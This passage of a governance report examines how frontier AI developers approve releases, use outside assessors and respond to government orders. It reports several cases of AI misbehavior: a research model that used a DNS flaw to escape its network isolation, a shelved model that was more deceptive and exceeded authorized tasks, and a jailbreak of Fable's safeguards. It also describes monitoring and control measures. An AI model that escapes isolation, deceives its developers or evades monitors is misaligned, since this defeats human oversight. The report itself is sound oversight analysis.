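Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objected that the rewrite dropped Anthropic's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about risk, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It later clarified that it could still pause development whenever it thought this appropriate.

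An employee who wants a pause is in a weaker position without the commitment, even if Anthropic is right about the competition. Under the old policy, the employee could point to a required safeguard that was missing. Now the employee may have to persuade executives that stopping is wise while a competitor is about to release something similar.

### Changing the rule instead of waiving it

Anthropic's earlier record shows that a company can change one of its own requirements instead of waiving it. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

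The change may well have been sensible, since a skilled employee with legitimate access is very hard to stop. The board also had to approve changes to the policy, so the chief executive could not make this one alone. Still, Anthropic changed the requirement itself, so its model did not need an exemption. Under NASA's system, a manager in this position would have asked the owner of the requirement for relief on one project, and the request would have stayed in that project's records.

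Anthropic described a smaller case in a review published in October 2024. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline in its policy, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that neither lapse had made its models meaningfully less safe, and it extended the deadline to six months so that staff would not rush.

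Anthropic missed a deadline and then relaxed the standard by extending it. That kind of change needs a good explanation, and Anthropic gave one. It also found and published the lapses itself. But the people who missed the deadline and the people who extended it worked for the same executives.

In March 2026, Anthropic posted a revised policy for employees who suspect a breach of the rules. It gives them more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation, which is useful for anyone not ready to make an accusation.

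### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Google DeepMind's February 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* named three internal councils that might review and approve the company's response when tests showed a model nearing a dangerous capability: an AGI Safety Council, a Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust and Compliance Council. The framework did not specify which council would decide a given case. The September 2025 edition calls for a review of the safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical levels.

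Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 requires staff to make a written case that they have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that its benefits outweigh the residual risk, and that the company can deploy it securely. The executive officers responsible for AI governance, or their delegates, then make the final decision. They must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to discover what the model could do. This duty is sensible because a team can keep a model's measured capabilities below a threshold by testing it halfheartedly.

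Under Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework*, research and product teams review a model's residual risk, with specialists from other fields as needed. A "leadership team" then asks for more information, requires more safeguards or approves the release. The people who built the model therefore help assess it, and the framework does not identify the leaders who decide.

xAI's August 2025 framework has numerical targets, such as a model answering fewer than one in 20 of a set of dangerous requests. It also plans for "risk owners", employees responsible for particular hazards. It has much less on who approves a launch or what happens if a risk owner objects.

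The table compares these rules with the six powers from the start of the report. Anthropic's column combines its 2025 decision rules with the powers that the trust gained in 2026.

| Power | OpenAI | Anthropic | The other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing the evidence | Company staff, with outside testers for some models | Company staff, with outside reviewers for some risk reports | Mostly company staff |
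| Setting the requirement | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Board, after consulting the trust | The company |
| Granting a waiver | Leadership, which can lower safeguards if a rival's are weaker | Board, by changing the policy | Mostly unspecified |
| Accepting residual risk | Chief executive or designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Councils at Google DeepMind; executives at Meta and Microsoft; unclear at xAI |
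| Auditing the work | Board committee can demand reports; outside assessors since November 2026 | Outside reviewers whom the trust approves | Varies |
| Stopping the release | Leadership, the board or its safety committee | Chief executive, Responsible Scaling Officer or board | Whoever approves releases |

The Navy's technical authority limits the options a manager may choose from, and none of these developers has an equivalent. Anthropic's trust and OpenAI's board committee are outside management, but they oversee a decision executives have already prepared.

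### Approval for internal use

A company that gives a new model to its own programmers can get most of the model's benefits and some of its dangers. The rules for this internal release are newer and looser than those for a public launch.

OpenAI's 2025 framework covers agents that only its own staff will use if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. If a model reaches the High threshold in biology, OpenAI needs protections against misuse only before external deployment, presumably because its employees are unlikely to be building weapons. If a model reaches High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also needs protections against the model acting against its developer's intentions, and it needs them before large-scale internal deployment. This makes sense because a model deployed internally that can break into computers is already inside the company's network.

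The 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* provides that a model with acceptable residual risk "may be approved for continued development and internal use", but does not specify who approves it. The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November now apply to this step, but the public rules do not name a person who must sign off on it.

Google DeepMind extended its safety case reviews in September 2025 to large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research. Calvin criticized Anthropic over internal deployments as well. The company wrote a second framework alongside its scaling policy to comply with new laws, and Calvin reads the second one as containing nothing binding about such deployments.

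One argument for exempting internal use from approval is that developers learn how a model behaves partly by working with it, and a long review would delay that learning. But the Hugging Face break-in happened before any launch. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. An approval process would have had to catch that mistake before the test began.

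### How outsiders score the rules

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which scores 12 developers' published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The decision-making criteria include whether each risk has an owner, whether managers have a risk committee that meets regularly, and whether the company has rules for deciding whether to launch. Separate criteria cover internal challenge, audit and board oversight.

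Overall scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 percent, so the low scores are only partly due to standards that no developer meets. Almost every company lacked a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate and a clear capability level at which it would pause development.

These scores rate published documents, several of which have since changed. A company may follow stricter rules than it publishes, or ignore its published ones. Scoring documents can also favor companies that are open about weak arrangements. For example, OpenAI says plainly that its leaders can act without the advisory group. That is easier to assess than a framework that says a "leadership team" decides without explaining how, although the two may work similarly in practice.

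The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has outside experts grade the companies for its *AI Safety Index*. The summer 2026 edition recommends that OpenAI end leadership's power to override the safety process. This would bring the advisory group's recommendation closer to a veto. But leadership would still appoint the group, choose its chair and decide each year who stays, so a chief executive who could not overrule the advisers might pick more agreeable ones. Ending the override would constrain leadership more if somebody else, such as the board committee, made the appointments.

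### The joint safety board and GPT-4

Microsoft and OpenAI once had a more independent approval body than today's advisory group. In 2021, they set up a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft was then OpenAI's largest investor and sold products built on its models. The board included representatives from both companies and had to approve major releases, so in principle neither company could launch one alone.

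In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing search users in India without the safety board's approval. When The New York Times reported this in June 2024, Microsoft at first denied it. The company then confirmed that it had mixed in results from the model in small tests, which the board had not reviewed beforehand. The board approved the tests later.

OpenAI's directors learned of the test by accident, when an employee told one of them about it in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting, according to Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman, the company's president, had mentioned the test in the meeting. Around the same time, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the paperwork and found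 that the safety board had approved only one.

According to Hagey, Altman told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that the company's lawyers had decided a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not have to go before the joint board. Murati checked with the company's top lawyer, who had not said so.

In these cases, people bypassed the Deployment Safety Board, or may have intended to, rather than outvoting it. An approval body's veto works only if something stops a release from going ahead without its approval. At a drug company, batches stay in quarantine until the quality unit releases them. A software team can send a new model to thousands of users by changing a setting, unless the system that serves the model requires the approver's authorization first.

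In November 2023, OpenAI's directors fired Altman after concluding that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days. Toner and two other directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats. This is indirect evidence about Appendix B, because the directors were not trying to reverse a release. But it suggests that a board may struggle to use its formal power over a chief executive whom the staff and the main investor support.

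The staff who produced safety evidence also came under pressure. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, safety staff had about a week to test it for catastrophic risks, and employees told The Washington Post that the company sent out launch party invitations before it knew the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

### Astra and the Critical threshold

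On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, would reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help. Fiegerman (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses work on new Astra model to boost safeguards* that OpenAI paused the internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Altman wrote the same day that the company was working to make Astra generally available and needed a little longer, "but hopefully not too long".

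OpenAI's 2025 framework called for the company to halt further development if a model reached the Critical threshold before it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that threshold.

In its May 2026 document, OpenAI said it had treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out. By that standard, pausing only some of the work in early August departed from the rule, or at least needed a recorded explanation. OpenAI could reply that it had only preliminary evidence that the model was Critical, but the practice it described covered such uncertain cases.

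OpenAI went further on August 18. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives both the Hugging Face incident and the evidence about Astra as reasons for stronger safeguards. OpenAI paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning intended for deployment, kept its largest training run on hold, and made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring checks every token (roughly, a word or piece of a word) that a model produces and adds about 20 percent to the computing cost. Constantin reports that it is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes.

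Altman announced the pause, and under Appendix B the decisions to start and end it belonged to him or someone he designated. He had already told customers to expect a short wait, and he was responsible for the revenue the company would lose during it. A separate technical authority is meant to avoid this conflict. Altman did choose to pause despite the real cost to the company, so the structure allowed caution but left it to his discretion.

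The board's Safety and Security Committee later cleared Astra, a check that Appendix B allows but does not require. Under the framework, OpenAI publishes its reasoning for major deployments but does not have to publish what the committee saw, what conditions it set or whether any member disagreed.

The group that produces the evidence may also have changed that month. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved its Preparedness team, the central group that tested models for catastrophic risks. The first version of the company's framework, from December 2023, had provided for both this team and the Safety Advisory Group, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026), a spokesperson said that research leads for cybersecurity,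 for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

The two accounts may describe the same reorganization. It would not have broken the approval rules, since Appendix B gives the Preparedness team no role, but it could still affect the evidence. Specialists who sit close to the researchers in their field may learn about new capabilities sooner, but a separate team with its own manager can more easily insist on a test that the researchers consider unnecessary. OpenAI has not published enough about the new reporting lines for outsiders to tell which effect is larger.

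### The model that OpenAI held back

GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that OpenAI's process can stop a launch. The company had planned to release the model in October 2026 but shelved it. Jain said it had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks people had authorized.

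In this case the company's own testers produced the evidence, a safety executive explained it in public, and the product did not ship. No outside body had ordered OpenAI to withhold it. The decision hurt the company less than it might have, because OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. But nobody could have been sure in September that the next version would behave better.

Jain gave the reasons for stopping the launch, but that does not establish who made the decision. Jain may have had enough standing to stop it alone, or may have persuaded Altman, or the advisory group may have recommended against launching. OpenAI has not published the group's recommendation. If Jain could block a release in practice, OpenAI has a stronger check than Appendix B provides, but that check depends on Jain's relationship with Altman and could disappear if staff change.

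In another stop that autumn, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. On September 20, a research model had used a flaw in the configuration of DNS, the internet's address system, to get around its network isolation and gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop its research models from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order. The control works on the computers that run the models, so it does not depend on each research team building its own off switch.

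OpenAI has complained that it makes such choices without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. In late November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed common standards that would require developers to show they had adequate safeguards each time their models were about to pass a set level of capability. They did not say who would enforce the standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

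### Anthropic's pause on general releases

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed the first phase of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. InfoCom reports that Anthropic told TechCrunch no safety incident had led to the training delay.

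The 14-day wait is unusual because it applies to one internal use of a model. Many of the older arrangements in this report hold a product until somebody approves it, whereas a fixed wait gives staff time to notice problems even if nobody has yet found a reason to object. Fourteen days could be too short for a problem that appears only after weeks of use.

During a pause on general releases, a company must still decide whether to use a model internally or offer it to selected customers, and either step exposes someone to the residual risk. The pause mainly addresses misuse by the public, which better filters could plausibly remedy. It does less to protect against a model that might misbehave inside Anthropic's own systems.

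Amodei announced these measures, but it is not publicly known whether the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust had to agree to them. Anthropic's policy allows the company to pause even when no rule requires it. If no rule required this pause, the company can also lift it when it chooses, and Amodei would be judging whether the filters had improved enough while competitors continued to release models.

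## Who audits AI developers and who receives the findings

Few people outside Anthropic will be able to check Amodei's judgment when he decides whether the company's filters have improved enough to end its pause on releases. Outsiders did get a much closer look inside the leading developers in 2026, but people call several kinds of work an "audit", and some have grown much faster than others.

### Three things called audits

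A developer might require its safeguards to block 99 of every 100 requests for help with a biological weapon. A model test measures how many requests the safeguards block. A review of the developer's risk argument examines whether that rate would be enough, given who might attack and how often they could try. A compliance check examines whether the developer followed its own process, such as whether staff tested the version that shipped and whether the right executive saw the result before approving the release.

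Outside groups now routinely test models. OpenAI has given them early versions of its models since GPT-4. These groups examined GPT-5's ability to work unattended for long periods, deceive people, plan laboratory work and carry out cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, still considers the field young, with few organizations able to do this work rigorously and securely.

Even an independent tester needs the developer's cooperation. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the access, including a "railfree" version of the model and its raw reasoning. METR (2026) disclosed that it had signed a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Readers can take these restrictions into account, but they cannot know what METR might have written without them.

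Reviews of a developer's risk argument are newer. In October 2025, Anthropic published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), on the danger that its models might act against people's intentions, with one review by its own staff and another by METR. The report concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". A few months later, METR assessed a similar danger from the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

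Outside compliance checks barely exist. The closest public example is Anthropic's October 2024 review of its own record. Besides the late tests described earlier, the review found that Anthropic had replaced some test tasks named in its policy without changing the policy, and that its tests in one subject area had not been designed to show the safety margin the policy required. The company decided it needed to track its compliance better. An outsider could hardly have found these lapses from published documents, and nobody outside the company has confirmed that the list was complete.

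### Schuett's internal auditor

Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, has proposed a permanent office for such checks. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), Schuett first applied to AI a popular model of corporate risk management that divides the work among three "lines". At an AI developer, the first line would be the researchers and product teams who build and release models and are responsible for managing the risks. The second line consists of safety, security and legal specialists who help and challenge those teams. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in building or protecting the models and tells the board of directors whether the other two lines are doing their jobs well.

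In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) argues that the board needs internal audit as a second source of information because executives may tell part-time directors what they think the directors want to hear. If a risk officer reported that a model's risk was low, the head of internal audit would tell the board how far to trust the method behind that estimate. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, learned of the GPT-4 test in India by chance. Schuett does not claim that an internal auditor would have prevented the crisis over Altman's dismissal.

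Internal auditors could examine how staff choose which dangerous capabilities to test for, since a developer may miss a capability because nobody looked for it. They could also sit in on discussions of worrying results, because people who want to release a model may play them down. They could attend meetings, interview staff and read internal documents to check whether the company follows its safety framework. Schuett thinks this check matters because a pause is so expensive that the people involved have a strong incentive to decide the safeguards are adequate.

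Auditors could also receive reports from whistleblowers. Suppose an engineer believes a model is showing early signs of seeking power, but the head of research wants to release it and threatens to fire the engineer. The engineer could go to internal audit, which could take the matter to the board without going through the head of research. Sensitive details would stay inside the company.

Schuett acknowledges three limits, the first of which is that auditing can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors could plausibly still have found flaws in its risk assessment. Fixing them might have taken weeks or months more. Whether that delay would have been a drawback depends on how serious the flaws were.

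Senior managers can also gain informal influence over internal auditors, regardless of formal reporting lines, so Schuett wants outside auditors as well. The quality of an internal audit office also depends on its staff. Few people know both AI and auditing, and there is no established method for auditing a frontier developer's risk management.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) addresses practical questions that Schuett left open, including who should do the audits and how often. An outside firm might be more independent than employees, but the developer would have to trust more people with its secrets. Frequent audits would keep up better with new models, but they would take more of the staff's time.

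### What developers disclose about internal checks

When Schuett examined public information, no frontier developer appeared to have an internal audit function. Companies have since described some parts of one. Anthropic has had staff write critical reviews of its risk reports and has a team whose job is to show how its alignment methods could fail. Schuett mentions that team as an example of what technically skilled auditors could do. But reviewing a colleague's argument is mostly second-line work, and Anthropic's public account of these reviews does not describe a separate office that reports to the board.

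Anthropic may also set up an internal audit function because a New York Stock Exchange listing would require one, and in early November 2026 it was preparing to sell shares to the public. But an audit team set up for investors would probably start with the accounts, and someone would still have to decide that its job included model testing.

Channels for reporting noncompliance are more developed. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, employees could anonymously report suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer and could take complaints about that officer to the board. Because the officer also approved releases, an employee who thought a release had broken the rules might have had to report it first to someone who had approved it, unless the complaint was about the officer's own conduct. The channels Anthropic added in 2026 reduce this problem.

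OpenAI commits to investigating violations that its employees report. Both companies depend on someone noticing a breach and being willing to report it. An internal auditor would look for unreported breaches, such as a test that staff quietly stopped running.

### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports give outsiders more substantial material to review than test scores. Under version 3 of its policy, the company publishes one every three to six months. Each report describes how Anthropic's models could cause a catastrophe, along with the evidence, the safeguards and the company's past decisions. The August 2026 report ran to 186 pages and covered misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

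Anthropic has more discretion over whether an outsider reviews a report. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi quotes the company's promise to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public reviews, which would let it publish a report without one. Since April 29, 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also had the power to request a review, so the company's managers no longer make the decision alone.

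The trust's power to approve reviewers is weaker than the power to choose them. The trustees can reject a reviewer who seems too friendly, but they then have to wait for Anthropic to propose another. Their approval is still a real safeguard, because they do not profit from a favorable review. OpenAI, by contrast, chooses its own assessors.

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. When METR (2026) reviewed a report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, it received passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A review can also lead to changes in the report. In May 2026, METR (2026) published two versions of its opinion on whether Anthropic's models could dangerously speed up AI research. The second version accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make.

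Anthropic does not pay METR for these opinions. METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation from developers, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. But developers do give it free access to their models and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. A developer that disliked a review could therefore give METR less access the next time.

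### METR's October 2026 review

On October 20, 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals the company did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, although according to thezvi, METR questioned the method.

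METR agreed mainly because it thought the models' capabilities were still limited, and put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that methods like these would detect a higher risk.

METR had also seen examples that were not in the public report, and these led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could warn readers about this, but they could not examine the examples themselves.

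The reason for METR's agreement matters to anyone approving a release, since an argument that a model is safe because it is not capable enough has to be made again for each stronger model. By the time METR's review of the July claim appeared, Anthropic had published the safety documentation for a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The review could inform later release decisions, but it came too late for that one.

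Two weeks after the October review, METR published evidence that such an argument might not hold for long. Anthropic had given METR about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because of help from AI. It cautioned that the speedup might apply only to well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade.

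Anthropic redacted much of this study. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both are sensible reasons for secrecy, but METR stated that the missing material included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Earlier in the year, METR had mostly been able to assure readers that redactions had not removed such findings.

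The study also came close to being a compliance check. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. In April 2026, the company clarified that this means doubling the overall rate of progress in AI capabilities. Ajeya Cotra of METR compared the study with the policy and thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. McCandlish said the company would publish its own account of where it stood. Cotra could make the comparison because Anthropic had published its policy and let METR see the internal data, and developers rarely do both.

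### Four assessors at OpenAI

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. Altman promised "employee-like access" at OpenAI too, and ten days later the company published principles for outside assessors. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, one principle was that the company should have time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Such a delay is common practice for security flaws because publishing one early would help attackers, but it also gives the company some control over when the public finds out.

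On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named the first four groups. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the program to its commitments under a White House accord. The four agreements differ considerably.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the most detailed public terms. From early December, its staff have six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behavior. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' raw reasoning. They can also see records of earlier tests and some safety case documents. OpenAI must approve each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

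Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. OpenAI sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public will not learn what it found on the unreleased model. Transluce can appeal disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt a release. The committee will also receive the full findings.

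Apollo Research will embed six researchers at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting their developer's control, whether tests can provoke such behavior, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its limits publicly as essential. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would put security or intellectual property at risk, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavorable.

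Apollo's terms also restrict how it can use information learned in conversation. For example, if an OpenAI engineer casually mentioned that a monitoring system was off for a week, Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it from other evidence. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how that limited its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing a misunderstanding, but it also lets OpenAI delay or soften the disclosure of an awkward fact that only its employees know.

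METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this review was narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. The two had also agreed in principle on a wider test of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but had not settled its scope.

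Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor training and fix unwanted behavior. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it is closer to engineering help than to an audit.

### The complaint about access

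Many AI safety researchers objected that these terms fell far short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This requirement may deter employees with concerns about the company from talking to Apollo.

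Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate. By early December, Nightingale researchers were concerned that OpenAI's limits on Apollo's access could prevent a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

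Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired made similar criticisms. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in. He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. According to thezvi, OpenAI had ostensibly fired the three for improperly sharing information during outside safety work. The firings may have been justified, and former employees may have grievances, but the firings could still make current employees more cautious with an assessor.

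OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. A spokesperson said assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved group. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

OpenAI has a fair point about starting small. An outsider who can read everything could leak the designs of an unreleased model, and no other developer had published a better working example to copy. More access also helps only if assessors have time to use it. The three outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose results were often wrong or overconfident. But even a short pilot could have let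 assessors talk freely to any employee. And thezvi noticed that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a gap that more time would not fix.

### Who can act on the findings

The table compares these arrangements with Schuett's proposal.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who reads the findings first | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
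| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | METR's donors; OpenAI gives access | OpenAI | No |
| METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports | Anthropic, with the trust's approval since April 2026 | METR's donors; Anthropic gives access | Anthropic | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI; the board committee gets an unredacted copy | Only through the committee |
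| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI | No |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | METR's donors; OpenAI gives access | OpenAI | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | Unclear | OpenAI's researchers | No |
| Schuett's internal audit (proposed) | The company, with oversight by the board | The company | The board | Only through the board |

None of these auditors can block a model's release the way a drug company's quality unit can block a batch. Published findings can embarrass a developer, which may be enough to change its next decision. Transluce has the most direct route to someone who could stop a release, because OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will read findings that the company's managers have not edited. But Transluce's six-week pilot ends in mid-January 2027, and OpenAI has not promised to hold its next model until the committee has read the report.

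## Approval by governments and legal duties on developers

A government can forbid a release, while the assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic can only criticize it. The US government came close to forbidding one in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models days after their launch. Most AI laws instead leave the release decision to the developer and regulate how the developer makes or explains it.

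### Licenses, duties and informal pressure

Under a license to release, a developer may not launch a product until an authority approves it. The FAA's type certificate for a new airliner is one example. China comes closest to requiring such a license for AI. Since 2023, companies there have had to undergo a security assessment and file with regulators before offering the public a chatbot that could influence public opinion. The assessment deals largely with political and other forbidden content. Neither the United States nor the EU requires a general license for frontier models.

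A self-assessment duty requires the developer to check its own product against legal requirements and take responsibility for the result. The EU's AI Act mostly relies on self-assessment for high-risk systems and frontier models, although an outside body must check some high-risk systems.

California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk and to follow the procedures they publish, but the state does not decide how much risk is acceptable.

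Officials can also informally press a developer to delay or change a release when no law requires it to comply. Such a request is hard to refuse if the same government can restrict the company's exports or cancel its contracts. The US government delayed GPT-5.6 in this way. Its scheme for early access to models and the White House Accord are also voluntary, though both put the government's requests in writing.

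### Early access under Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defense. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model".

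Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other "trusted partners". They can also work with the government to select those partners, which might include banks or companies that run power grids.

The reviewers gain evidence about the model, but the order gives them no power to stop its release. Under Section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorizes a mandatory license or permit for new AI models. The test also covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not bring a model under it.

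The Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks.

### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power. According to Anthropic, a letter from the department arrived on June 12 barring access by foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, without giving specific details of the national security concern. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so everyone lost access.

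Officials had first tried informal pressure. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw in Fable's safeguards was, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around the safeguards. He considered the flaw serious enough to help someone operate a cyberweapon, and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or pull the model. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

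The United States and Britain both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, so the US government had already had a chance to look for such problems. A regulator should be able to change its mind when new evidence appears, as the FAA did when it grounded the 737 MAX. But the FAA has published airworthiness standards, while Anthropic had no equivalent standard for which jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) were serious enough to justify a recall.

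The legal basis was also questionable. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a license for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented.

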